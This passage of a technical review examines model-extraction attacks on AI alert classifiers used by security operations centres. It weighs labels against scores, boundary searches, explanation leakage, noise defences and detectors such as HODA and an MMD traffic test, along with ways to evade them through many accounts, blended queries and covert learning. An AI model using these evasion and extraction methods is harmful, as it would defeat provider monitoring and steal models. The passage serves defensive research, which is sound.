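They also tested whether explanations help the attacker. Many services can list the features that most influenced a verdict. Using that list to decide which fields to change gave no overall advantage over picking fields at random. Some explanations also include cut-off values for each feature, which did help, but the attacker could compute equally good ones from their own data. These results cover two popular explanation tools in their standard settings. The explanations that Khouna and colleagues used reveal the classifier's decision boundary and are much more dangerous. *SoK* (2026), a review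 of such attacks, argues that any interface should be judged by what it lets an attacker learn and how many queries that takes.

A trained surrogate is unlikely to match a neural network perfectly, however many queries the attacker sends. Jagielski and colleagues found that randomness in training prevents an exact match, and that even tiny variations in how graphics chips carry out the arithmetic are enough to prevent one. An attacker who trains twice on the same answers gets two slightly different models. An imperfect copy is still useful if it shares the target's mistakes that the attacker wants to exploit.

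### What the attacker needs first

The loop has to start from inputs that resemble the ones the attacker cares about, because the target might put random numbers all in one category, and the surrogate would learn nothing about the others. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* also describes "data-free" attacks, in which the attacker has no relevant examples and gradually improves artificial ones using the target's answers. These attacks need less data, but they use queries to find the right region of the input space.

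The attacker also needs some idea of which features the target uses. A surrogate trained without data on which program launched a command can't learn a rule that depends on it. The attacker can test many guesses against one set of saved answers. Tramèr and colleagues worked out several undocumented details of Amazon's processing by building a copy for each guess and checking whether it agreed with the target.

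The number of queries needed depends on the model and the method. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) allowed 102,400 queries for copying small image classifiers from their labels. In one of its attacks, the attacker starts with 100 images, ten per category, and doubles the collection in each of ten rounds. At Amazon's 2016 price, 102,400 queries would cost about ten dollars. The time might matter more, because a classifier that takes two seconds per alert, like the one that judged the accountant's spreadsheet, would need more than two days to answer them one at a time.

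### Why alerts and files are harder than images

Researchers have also copied malware classifiers. *Bypassing antivirus detection* (2023) describes a study that combined active learning with transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from a related task. But security lacks several things that make images convenient for this work.

A classifier can still label an image after someone changes a few pixels, and it can label the blurry average of two images, but a file with random changes may no longer run, and there is no average of a finance macro and a password-dumping tool. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which an attacker calculates the ideal combination of features to query but may then find that no real input has it. If a product accepts alert records directly, the attacker can send it impossible alerts and still get answers, but those answers are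 a poor guide to the alerts that a real attack would raise.

Magara and colleagues found that adding the mixed examples and the search for boundaries raised fidelity by 5.9 percentage points on datasets with numerical fields, compared with only moving single fields past the cut-off values, but lowered it by 1.7 points on datasets made up entirely of categories. One likely reason is that there is no halfway point between two categories to query. This could matter for alerts because many of their most useful fields are categories, such as the program that launched the command and the attack technique that the rule is meant to catch.

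The attacker also can't control some features. The accountant's alert included how common the command was at other companies, a figure that a customer can't set and may not see. This is a more serious obstacle than Amazon's hidden ranges, which depended only on the number the attacker had sent. If the provider looks up a feature in its own data, two queries that look identical to the attacker can get different verdicts, and the surrogate can't learn what caused the difference.

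Malicious examples are scarce as well. If one alert in ten thousand is real, a budget of 102,400 queries spent on ordinary alerts would include about ten attacks. An intruder can add their own malware but will still lack examples of everyone else's. Magara and colleagues tested a similar shortage by giving the attacker only 6 of the 17 crop types, or 4 of the 10 digits. Cut-off values computed from the attacker's own data had previously worked as well as the service's, but now gave 5.4 points less fidelity. They still gave about 20 points more than having no cut-off values.

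Finally, the target may change during the attack. *Evasive Windows Malware* (Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues, 2020) observes that antivirus products and malware evolve continuously in response to each other. Suppose the provider of the toy classifier raises its bias from 0.5 to 1 after the attacker's second query. The third score is then 0.5 instead of 0.378, and the attacker calculates *w*₂ = −0.5. The true value is −1 both before and after the update, so the copy matches neither version. An attacker can avoid this by sending all the queries in one quick batch, which is easy with three queries but much harder with a hundred thousand.

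## What returning only a label takes away from the attacker

The fastest attacks all depend on the score. If the service returns only a label, an attacker can't set up equations for the weights of a logistic regression, and can't tell apart two decision-tree leaves that share a label. They can still copy the classifier, but they need more queries.

### How much an answer can carry

A counting argument gives the smallest number of queries that could be enough. Suppose the service has *K* possible labels and the attacker sends *n* queries. They will see one of at most *K*ⁿ sequences of answers. If the target could be any of |*H*| models, and the attacker wants to be certain which one it is, there must be at least one sequence for each model:

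*K*ⁿ ≥ |*H*|, and therefore *n* ≥ log₂|*H*| / log₂*K*

Each answer carries at most log₂*K* bits of information, where *K* is the number of possible labels, and in the worst case the attacker needs log₂|*H*| bits to identify the model from a set *H* of candidates. Choosing queries cleverly can't overcome this limit, because every answer still divides the remaining candidates into at most *K* groups.

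A label chosen from six categories carries at most 2.58 bits. AIDR's router adds a confidence score, and a score with two decimals can take 101 values. Together they allow 606 possible answers, so each answer can carry up to 9.24 bits. Replacing the score with a seventh category, "unsure", would lower the limit to 2.81 bits.

| What the service returns | Possible answers | Bits per answer, at most | Fewest answers that could single out one model in a million |
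|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malicious | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Six categories | 6 | 2.58 | 8 |
| Six categories or "unsure" | 7 | 2.81 | 8 |
| Six categories and a two-decimal score | 606 | 9.24 | 3 |

The number of models an attacker has to consider depends on what they already know. If they have AIDR's published prompt and suspect that it uses one of twenty public language models, two labels could in principle be enough to identify the model. In practice they would need more, because the twenty models would agree about most alerts. At the other extreme, a network with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits, and determining them all would take at least 6.2 million six-way labels. An attacker rarely needs to do that, because many settings of the weights produce identical behaviour and others differ only on inputs the attacker doesn't care about.

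The formula limits how fast the attacker can learn, but not how much in total, because each query adds information and the formula doesn't cap the number of queries. With enough queries, they can find out the label for any region of inputs that interests them.

Answers often carry much less than the limit, because an answer that the attacker could have predicted gives them almost no information. If a two-label classifier flags one alert in ten thousand, its answers to ordinary alerts carry about 0.0015 bits each on average. An attacker who only watched the daily stream would need about 680 alerts to collect one bit. To get close to a full bit from each query, they have to send inputs for which both labels seem about equally likely.

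### Finding the boundary without a score

The toy classifier from the previous section, with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, shows how to do this. Suppose it labels an input malicious when its score is above 0.5. The attacker already knows that (1, 0) is malicious and (0, 1) is benign, so the decision boundary must cross the line between them. They query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat:

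| Query | Label |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | malicious |
| (0.25, 0.75) | malicious |
| (0.125, 0.875) | benign |
| (0.1875, 0.8125) | malicious |

After 20 queries, the attacker has located the crossing point, (1/6, 5/6), to within a millionth of the line's length. The same search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) finds a crossing at (0, 0.5). The decision boundary is the straight line through both points, *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ + 0.5.

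The attacker still doesn't know the weights. The boundary is the line 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 = 0, but 20*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ + 5 = 0 describes the same line. A copy with weights (20, −10) and bias 5 gives the same label as the target on every input, but its score for the input (0, 0) is 0.993, while the target's is 0.622. The attacker could rule out the copy with the target's score for that one input, but not with any number of labels.

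This loss is permanent, but it doesn't hurt every attacker. An intruder who wants a script that the classifier will label benign needs to know only where the boundary is. If the SOC closes benign alerts only when the classifier's confidence is above some threshold, the intruder doesn't know how far past the boundary the script has to be. They can allow for this by putting the script well past the boundary, because a logistic regression's confidence increases with distance from it.

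With *d* features, the boundary is a hyperplane (a flat surface in *d* dimensions), and *d* points on it are normally enough to determine it. Locating each point to a precision of one in a million takes a binary search of 20 queries, so an attacker facing 20 features needs about 400 queries, plus a few to find starting pairs with opposite labels. With unrounded scores, the attacker would need 21 queries. No label-only method could use many fewer than 400, because the boundary depends on 20 numbers of about 20 bits each and each label provides at most one bit.

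Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind on linear classifiers in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their two-category logistic regressions, where it took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as solving equations from scores. They also tried the loop of querying and retraining a surrogate, which needed only 827 labels on average to match the target on over 99% of test inputs. For models with several categories, where Lowd and Meek's attack doesn't work, the gap between labels and scores was wider:

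| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement of the label-only copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two categories | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several categories | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Requiring a hundred times more queries adds only limited protection, because the attack needed very few to begin with. At Amazon's 2016 price, the cost rises from about three cents to $2.60 for 26,000 queries. At two seconds per query, the attack takes 14 hours instead of nine minutes, which gives the provider more time to notice it.

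Boundary search assumes that an input gets the same label every time, so random noise in the answers would force the attacker to repeat queries. It also has to move smoothly along a line between two inputs, which Lowd and Meek acknowledged is impossible if the service itself converts categories, such as program names, into numbers. Tramèr and colleagues found that the retraining loop worked about as well on linear models with or without that restriction, so an attacker facing alert records full of categories would probably use the loop.

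### Labels and scores on the same target

For larger models, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that copy one target several times and change only what it returns. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports such a comparison for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The figures are the accuracy of the copy:

| How the attacker got images to send | Full scores | Rounded scores | Labels only |
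|---|---|---|---|
| Took existing images from elsewhere | 87.3% | 86.9% | 83.5% |
| Altered a few starting images step by step | 75.5% | 73.4% | 62.6% |

The attacker lost 4 points in one case and 13 in the other when the scores were hidden. The difference is probably because a slightly altered image usually keeps its label, so often only a change in the score would give the attacker new information. Better training can recover part of the loss. With the best of seven training methods, the attacker who used existing images reached 86.2% from labels and 87.9% from full scores.

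An attacker who receives scores can ignore them, which limits how much a provider can achieve by distorting them. One defence in the same comparison changed the scores so much that a copy trained on them reached only 75.1%, but a copy trained on only the top label still reached 83.5%. If the label stays correct and the attacker knows to ignore the scores, no change to the scores can protect a model better than leaving them out.

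The survey also describes a test on medical images in which copies made from labels alone did slightly better than copies made from scores. The target was 85.7% accurate. The survey's table lists the copies' accuracy as 34.7% with scores and 36.3% with labels, but its text gives 37.1% and 40.2%. The table is probably right, because the survey's next experiment starts from a model with an accuracy of 36.3%. Labels can't contain more information than scores, since anyone with the scores has the labels too. But the attacker had sent images very unlike the target's training data, and training on the scores for such images may have made the copy less accurate. Both copies were also so poor that the gap between them is weak evidence about good ones.

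A better attack can more than make up for missing scores. In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks that generate their own images, one using scores and the other using only labels. On the ten-category photographs, the label-only copy was 89.0% accurate and the score-based copy 91.1%. On a similar set with a hundred categories, the label-only copy was far more accurate, at 68.7% against 52.3%. The attacks differed in more than the output they used, so these results can't isolate the value of a score, but they show that a defender can't assume an attacker restricted to labels will get a worse copy.

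All of these experiments measured accuracy rather than fidelity, and even a high-fidelity copy leaves an intruder in some doubt. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes copies of a chest X-ray classifier that agreed with the target on about 96% of images. When the researchers randomly switched off parts of a copy, agreement stayed near 96%, even though the altered versions differed from one another. Different models can therefore match a target's labels about equally well. An intruder whose copy had similar agreement wouldn't know whether their own script was among the 4% of inputs that the copy and the target label differently, though they could train several copies and trust only the scripts that all of them label benign.

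### Exact recovery from labels

The exact attacks on neural networks that use scores measure how the output's slope changes when a ReLU unit switches on or off. Labels have no slope, but the decision boundary changes direction at the same places. It consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend occurs where a unit switches. An attacker can use the bends as follows:

1. Explore the decision boundary and collect many points where it bends.
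2. Measure the direction of the flat piece on each side of every bend.
3. Group the bends that belong to one unit, and calculate its weights and bias from them, up to a shared plus or minus sign.
4. Work out the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the unit is active. Then do the same for the next layer.

Step 4 was the main obstacle. The number of operations required by a 2024 method grew exponentially with the size of the network. A 2025 method appeared to reduce this to polynomial growth, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this isn't always true of deep networks. A unit that is almost always active produces hardly any bends, and its switches become exponentially harder to observe with depth. If the attacker ignores even one such unit, the copy contains a significant error. The researchers therefore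 proposed using the following layer to recover the missing weights.

A year later, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same team (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaced the slow part of step 4 and carried out the whole attack on trained networks. The earlier method walked along the boundary from 100 to 1,000 starting points per unit. The new one needs about 50 bends per unit and can usually reuse those from step 1, so it often needs no further queries. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and were trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Every copy gave the same label as its target on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs.

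Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't show how well the copies match on actual digits or clothes. The attackers also knew the number and size of the layers, could send any numbers they liked, and relied on high-precision arithmetic in the target. As with logistic regression, the labels didn't determine the scale of the network's internal scores. Such attacks are still far from working on a language model like the 30-billion-parameter one that Khanna and colleagues trained. But the 2026 result shows that hiding the scores of a small network doesn't keep its weights secret.

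### What explanations add

Labels, rounded scores and full scores have a natural order, because anyone who has the full score and the label can work out the rest. Explanations can reveal more than any of them. One type, the gradient, states how quickly the model's output changes as each feature changes. For the toy classifier, the gradient of *w*·*x* + *b* is simply the list of weights:

| Answer to the query (0, 0) | What the attacker learns | Queries to copy a linear classifier with 20 features |
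|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | Which side of the boundary the input is on | About 400, and the scale stays unknown |
| "Malicious", 0.62 | An approximate equation | 21 for a rough copy, more for a better one |
| "Malicious", 0.62245933… | A practically exact equation | 21 |
| The same, with the gradient (2, −1) | All the weights | 1 |

Gradients also help with more complex models. *SoK* cites an experiment in which a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned labels. Attackers can also use explanations that give the nearest input with a different label, like those that Khouna and colleagues used. In one study of income data, 1,000 queries that returned such explanations produced a copy with about 93% fidelity, although the attacker knew only the distribution of each individual feature.

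Explanations that only rank or highlight important features help the attacker less consistently. *SoK* reports gains of 1 to 9 percentage points on four image datasets, while Magara and colleagues found no overall gain from ranked features on tabular data. *SoK* concludes that no family of explanations is unsafe in every setting. Switching explanations off may not be enough, because an attacker who still gets scores can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time.

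Security tools often explain their labels in words, and these explanations can also reveal how the classifier works. When Khanna and colleagues first optimised their model's instructions for accuracy alone, the resulting instructions were full of fixed rules, such as labelling an alert benign if the activity's prevalence score reached 70. If an explanation repeated that rule, an intruder would learn the exact cut-off from one query, whereas finding it from labels alone would take about seven queries on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers changed the method because such rules were brittle and led to explanations that didn't help analysts, but the change also reduced what an explanation could reveal. An intruder can still learn which field to work on from a vague reason, such as "this command is common here".

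### What the SOC gives up

Hiding scores can disable the feature that the customer is paying for. The analysts who worked with Khanna and colleagues were willing to have alerts closed automatically if 98% of those closed were benign, and moved up the queue if 99% of those moved were malicious. The system meets such targets by acting only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. In the test week, it could close 65% of the benign alerts this way. At an hour per alert, that saves 650 hours per thousand benign alerts.

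The researchers also tried a confidence model that they hadn't trained for the task. Its scores clustered around 0.73 whether or not the verdict was right, so no useful threshold existed and the share of benign alerts that the system could close fell to zero. A SOC that receives no score is in much the same position, because it has to either trust every "benign" label or check them all.

Someone also has to keep the threshold up to date. Khanna and colleagues set theirs using two weeks of alerts, in which 98% of the alerts above it were benign. The following week, only 90.8% were, so about one in eleven of the closed alerts would have been malicious. A SOC that sees only labels can notice these mistakes, but it needs the scores to correct them by raising the threshold.

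An attacker may be a paying customer, so the provider can't keep scores from attackers by showing them only to customers. Some products also expose scores to outsiders, as Proofpoint's email filter once did.

Rounding the confidence score is a possible compromise. Khanna and colleagues found that their system's confidence was usually either very high or very low, so a SOC would lose little if it received only "high", "medium" or "low". Two labels with three levels make six possible answers, or 2.58 bits, compared with 7.66 bits for two labels with a two-decimal score. The rounding has to suit the SOC's threshold. If scores have one decimal, everything from 0.95 upwards becomes 1.0, which works for a SOC that closes alerts at 0.95 but not for one that needs 0.98. Rounding also offers only modest protection, since the attacker lost only 0.4 and 2.1 points in the photograph experiment.

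The other option is to keep the threshold on the provider's server and return only the action to take. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a policy that could work this way. In a simulated company network, a language model judged alerts and could close one if it was at least 70% confident that the alert was benign. It removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also removed 31–44% of the attacks from the analysts' queue. Canale then added fixed rules outside the model that required 90% confidence and stopped the model from closing any alert that earlier stages had rated as very risky. The rules recovered about a third of the lost attacks.

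Canale wanted to stop the model from dismissing attacks, not to prevent extraction. But a provider could run the same kind of policy on its server and return only "close" or "send to an analyst". The SOC could still close alerts automatically, and no score would leave the server. The attacker could still search for the boundary between the two answers, which is the boundary an intruder most wants to find.

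A third possible answer can reveal the missing scale. Suppose the toy classifier returns "close" when the probability of malice is below 0.05, "urgent" when it is above 0.95, and "review" in between. With *x*₂ fixed at 0, an attacker can search along *x*₁ and find that the answer changes at −1.722 and 1.222. Between these points, *w*·*x* + *b* rises from −2.944 to 2.944. An attacker who knows the two thresholds can divide this rise, 5.888, by the distance between the points, 2.944, to get the true weight on *x*₁, which is 2.

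If customers can adjust the threshold, an attacker could learn even more by submitting the same alert repeatedly at different thresholds and seeing when the label changes. Seven queries would be enough to find the score to two decimals. To hide its scores, a provider would have to set the threshold itself or limit how often customers can change it.

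## Whether a classifier that keeps no record is harder to copy

Returning only a label forces an attacker to send more queries. Deleting those queries from the server afterwards doesn't slow the attacker down, because extraction depends only on the attacker's own records.

### The attacker's own record

To train a surrogate, an attacker needs a table of inputs and the target's answers. Two servers could run the same stateless classifier, so that each answer is a fixed function of the current input, *y* = *C*(*x*). One server might delete each query after answering it, while the other saves every query but never uses what it has saved. An attacker who sends both servers the same first input gets the same answer, and if they use that answer to choose the next input, they will choose the same one for both. The two tables therefore stay identical however many queries the attacker sends, and the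 attacker can train an equally good surrogate from either.

Statelessness even helps attackers a little, because they can combine answers from different accounts when no answer depends on who sent the query or what came before it. For example, three people could each send one of the three queries that revealed the toy classifier's weights, then solve the equations together.

What does protect a model is a limit on the number of answers. *OML* (2024), a paper on how developers can distribute models and still control their use, proves that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. It also gives a cap on the number of answers, *N*, that a provider must enforce to prevent a copy with error *ε*:

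*N* < *c*·(*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*²

Here *d* measures the model's complexity, *δ* is a small probability of failure and *c* is a constant. A cap that prevents even a rough copy, with an error of 10%, must be a hundred times lower than one that only prevents a copy with an error of 1%. The formula assumes random inputs, and an attacker who chooses inputs cleverly may need fewer. To enforce any such cap, the provider has to keep a record of how many answers it has given.

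### What deletion does protect

Deleting queries prevents several other attacks, most of which threaten the SOC's data:

| What the server doesn't keep | What this prevents | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Context from earlier alerts | Text that an intruder planted in one alert changing the verdict on the next | The SOC's verdicts |
| Other customers' queries | One customer finding out what another has sent | SOC data |
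| Old alerts | An intruder or a dishonest employee reading them | SOC data |
| Old alerts with their verdicts | A thief training a surrogate on them | SOC data and the model |

The last row is an exception to the argument about the two servers. A provider's log of a million alerts and verdicts is a ready-made training set, better than most attackers could put together because the alerts are real and come from many organisations. Someone who steals the log can train a surrogate without querying the classifier. A provider can prevent this by deleting the log.

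This benefit is narrow, though. Each SOC usually keeps its own alerts and verdicts, which a thief with a stolen account can read. A thief who can reach the provider's logs may also be able to reach the weight file, which is worth more than any surrogate.

### What the provider gives up

Without a record, a provider can't limit how many queries each customer sends. But a limit would have to leave room for honest use, which is heavy in a SOC. The SOC that Khanna and colleagues worked with processes about 11,000 events a day. An attacker allowed that many queries a day could collect the 102,400 labels used in the image experiments in under ten days, and the 400 labels needed to copy a linear classifier with 20 features in less than an hour. A limit would therefore stop someone with a small trial account, but not someone posing as a large customer.

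A provider that keeps no record can't compare a customer's queries with one another, so it can't see when they form a search for the decision boundary. Each query near the boundary looks like any other difficult case, even if it is one of twenty that keep halving the distance to it. The provider also can't respond to suspicious behaviour, for example by slowing its answers or hiding the scores, because the response would depend on earlier queries.

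### Three detectors

How much the lack of a record matters depends on how well detection works. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the provider build its own surrogate of the classifier, as an attacker would. A monitor trains a decision tree on each customer's queries and the answers returned, and checks how much the tree has learned.

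The monitor measures learning with entropy, which says how mixed a set of labels is. A set that is half benign and half malicious has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with only one label has an entropy of 0. A good tree sorts a mixed set of test examples into leaves that each contain mostly one label. The drop in entropy, averaged over the examples, is the tree's information gain. The monitor divides the gain of the customer's tree by the gain of the target and calls the result the extraction status:

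status = 100 × gain(customer's tree) / gain(target)

Suppose half the test examples are benign and half are malicious. If every leaf of the target is 99% pure, the target's information gain is 0.92 bits. A customer's tree whose leaves are 90% pure has a gain of 0.53 bits, which is 58% of the target's, so that customer's status is 58%.

The researchers also designed a version that needs fewer resources and doesn't store queries. For each customer and each leaf of the target, it keeps only the lowest and highest value of each feature that the customer has tried. If a leaf covers sizes from 40 to 60 and a customer has tried 45 and 55, they have explored half of it. This works only for numerical features, which rules out many fields in an alert.

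Kesarwani and colleagues tested both versions on decision trees hosted by BigML. In one test, ten attackers simultaneously ran the tree-copying attack of Tramèr and colleagues. After 1,000 queries each, the status was 28% for a single attacker, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five. A monitor that tracked each account separately would have greatly underestimated what the group knew. Checking every group is impractical, since 1,000 customers can form about eight trillion groups of five. The researchers instead build a group one customer at a time, adding whoever increases its knowledge the most, which takes only about 5,000 checks.

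The study reports the extraction status but no detection or false-alarm rates. The status shows what a customer could know, not what they intend, so a large SOC that used the service normally for a year might also reach a high status.

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) looks for signs that a customer's inputs are unlike the target's training data. It saves 5 or 11 versions of the classifier from different stages of training and runs every query through all of them. The versions are numbered from zero, and an input's hardness is the number of the version from which its label stays the same. If five versions label a photograph "frog, cat, cat, cat, cat", its hardness is 1. In a test with ten categories, most normal photographs had low hardness, while most of the attackers' images had medium or high hardness.

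HODA counts how many of a customer's queries have each hardness, and compares these counts with the normal pattern. Its statistic is the Pearson distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of counts. Here is an invented example with 100 queries per customer:

| | Hardness 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pattern | 70 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | |
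| Honest customer | 66 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 0.001 |
| Attacker | 15 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 1.715 |

The alarm threshold is the largest distance found among 40,000 random samples of normal inputs. For five versions and 100 queries, the threshold was 0.044 in the ten-category test.

The researchers simulated 10,000 honest customers and 10,000 attackers for each of four attacks. With 11 versions and 100 queries per customer, HODA caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 0.02% of honest customers. VarDetect, Pal and colleagues' detector, caught under 17% of the attackers who used existing images from other sources, though it did much better with 500 queries.

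A SOC that sends a million alerts a quarter fills 10,000 batches of 100. If the provider checked every batch, a false-alarm rate of 0.02% would produce about two false alarms a quarter. The real number could be higher, because the simulated honest customers sent random photographs from the same collection as the training data, whereas real alerts come in bursts.

An attacker can also hide their queries among normal ones. When 90% of the queries were normal, HODA failed to reliably catch attackers who used existing images against the ten-category classifier, even after 4,000 queries. Hiding this way required ten times as many queries in total. A SOC customer could do it with fewer extra queries, because their own network produces normal alerts all day and the labels on those alerts also help to train the surrogate.

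A newer detector tests a whole window of traffic, which can come from one account or many. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, convert each query into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then compare the new window *X* with a window *Y* of past honest traffic, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

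MMD² = (average similarity within *X*) + (average similarity within *Y*) − 2 × (average similarity between *X* and *Y*)

If both windows contain the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the result would be 0.3. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest windows with one another, so they didn't need examples of attacks.

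The tests covered 14 combinations of attack queries and honest queries, in windows of 1,500 queries. The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of honest windows and caught every window made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows when a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% when a twentieth did. In a further test on five of the combinations, with windows of 100 queries, it caught only 4.8% of windows when a tenth of the queries came from an attacker.

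The detector also depends on clean reference data. When attack queries made up 5% of that data, it raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows and caught almost none of the windows with a 5% attacker share. An attacker could therefore weaken the detector by querying slowly while the provider collects reference data.

None of these studies used security alerts, and results from one kind of data may not carry over to another. Liu, Guo and Dong tested PRADA, an earlier detector designed for image classifiers, on text queries without modifying it. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49% of attackers.

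### Adding noise instead of keeping a record

A stateless server can still make its answers less reliable. Suppose it flips each benign or malicious label with a probability of 20%, and makes a fresh random choice every time. An attacker can send the same input repeatedly and take the most common answer:

| Times the attacker sends the input | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
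| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.42% |
| 25 | 0.04% |

In the last row of the table, the attacker sends each of the 400 queries in the attack on a linear classifier 25 times, for a total of 10,000, and can expect to get every label right in most attempts. A server that keeps no record can't detect this repetition. An honest SOC sends each alert once and gets the wrong verdict on one in five.

Adding more noise doesn't help the defender much. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that an attacker can overcome any constant flip rate *ρ* below one half by repeating queries. The number of repeats grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*ρ*)², so raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% requires nine times as many. In an experiment with 64 features, they needed 900 queries to copy a linear classifier without noise. With 40% of the labels flipped, they needed 36,546, using a method more efficient than plain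 repetition. At Amazon's price, the cost rose from 9 cents to $3.65.

*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* found a similar effect in a network whose labels vary because it converts its inputs into random pulses. The researchers copied the network, then used the copy to alter images of digits so that the original would mistake each for a specific other digit. This worked on 1.9% of images when the attacker had queried each training input once, and on 12% when they had queried each five times and taken the majority label. For an ordinary network, it worked on 11.4%. Repeating queries didn't remove all the protection. With or without voting, the copy agreed with the random network on about 90% of unaltered digits, while a copy of the ordinary network agreed with its original on 96%.

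The server can defeat plain repetition by giving the same input the same noise every time. It could combine each input with a secret key to compute a number that looks random but is always the same for that input, and flip the label if the number falls in the lowest fifth of its range. Sending the alert 25 times would then produce the same answer 25 times, and the server would need to store only the key.

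Alternatively, the server could make a random choice the first time it sees an input and store that choice for later. The two methods look the same to an attacker, but storing the choices requires a growing table of everything customers have sent. The secret key is clearly better, so a server loses nothing by being stateless for this task.

An attacker can get around permanent noise by changing a detail that doesn't matter, such as a file name, which produces a new random choice. Fifteen harmless variations are then about as useful as fifteen repeats would be with fresh noise. Permanent noise also helps intruders, because about one malicious script in five would always pass as benign. An intruder would need about five attempts on average to find one and could then reuse it.

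A server can limit the damage to honest users by adding noise only near the decision boundary. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) analyses a server that labels inputs in one region by coin toss and answers correctly elsewhere. If 10% of inputs fall in that region, honest users get a wrong label 5% of the time. Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker's copy is also wrong 5% of the time on average, because a model with the opposite labels in the noisy region fits the answers equally well.

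Their attacker draws inputs at random, but one who chooses them could do better. If the attacker submits the same input ten times, the labels always agree outside the noisy region and almost never agree inside it, where each label is a coin toss. The attacker can use this difference to find both edges of the region. If the decision boundary is a straight line through the middle of the region, the attacker can then locate it halfway between the edges.

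### Many accounts and ordinary-looking queries

Storing queries by account does not guarantee protection either, because an attacker with enough accounts can defeat it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies wanted to train their own models on the output, a practice known as distillation. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

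That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. An attacker who needed only 102,400 labels could send about four queries from each of 24,000 accounts, and a detector that waits for 100 queries per account would never run. Getting that many accounts is harder if the product is sold to organisations through contracts, as many security tools are, than if anyone can sign up with an email address.

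Pooling the traffic solves this only if the attack makes up enough of it. Suppose a provider serves 1,000 SOCs that each send 11,000 alerts a day. An attacker who collects 102,400 labels over ten days accounts for less than 0.1% of the traffic, far below the 5% at which Liu, Guo and Dong's detector already missed four in ten windows.

The provider first has to find the related accounts, and the best clues may not be in the queries. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing among accounts it traced to DeepSeek, one of the three companies. Individual queries can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times.

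Attackers can also spread their queries over several providers. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described this in a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. According to the advisory, the companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The agencies recommend that providers share information about suspicious activity and watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

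Detection also has theoretical limits. In 2021, Canetti and Karchmer introduced covert learning, in which an attacker's queries look random to any observer with realistic computing power, but the attacker holds a secret that makes the answers useful. Karchmer later used this idea to show that attackers can evade any efficient detector that relies on the pattern of queries and doesn't flag ordinary users, even when the target is only a decision tree of moderate size. The proof assumes that a problem widely used in cryptography is as hard as cryptographers believe. It doesn't show how to disguise queries as realistic alerts, but it means that better statistics can't solve the detection problem in general.

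*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem, in which people repeatedly try to get a forbidden request past a safety classifier. It also found that keeping a record helps, but that attackers can adapt to it.

Responding to suspected extraction can do more harm than the extraction itself. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, a chatbot user gets a slightly worse answer, but a SOC could get a wrong verdict on a real attack. An intrusion also tends to produce many unusual and similar alerts, which is the pattern extraction detectors look for, so a provider that automatically blocked or misled suspicious customers might do so when they most needed the service.

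Defences can still make extraction much less productive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out its answer.

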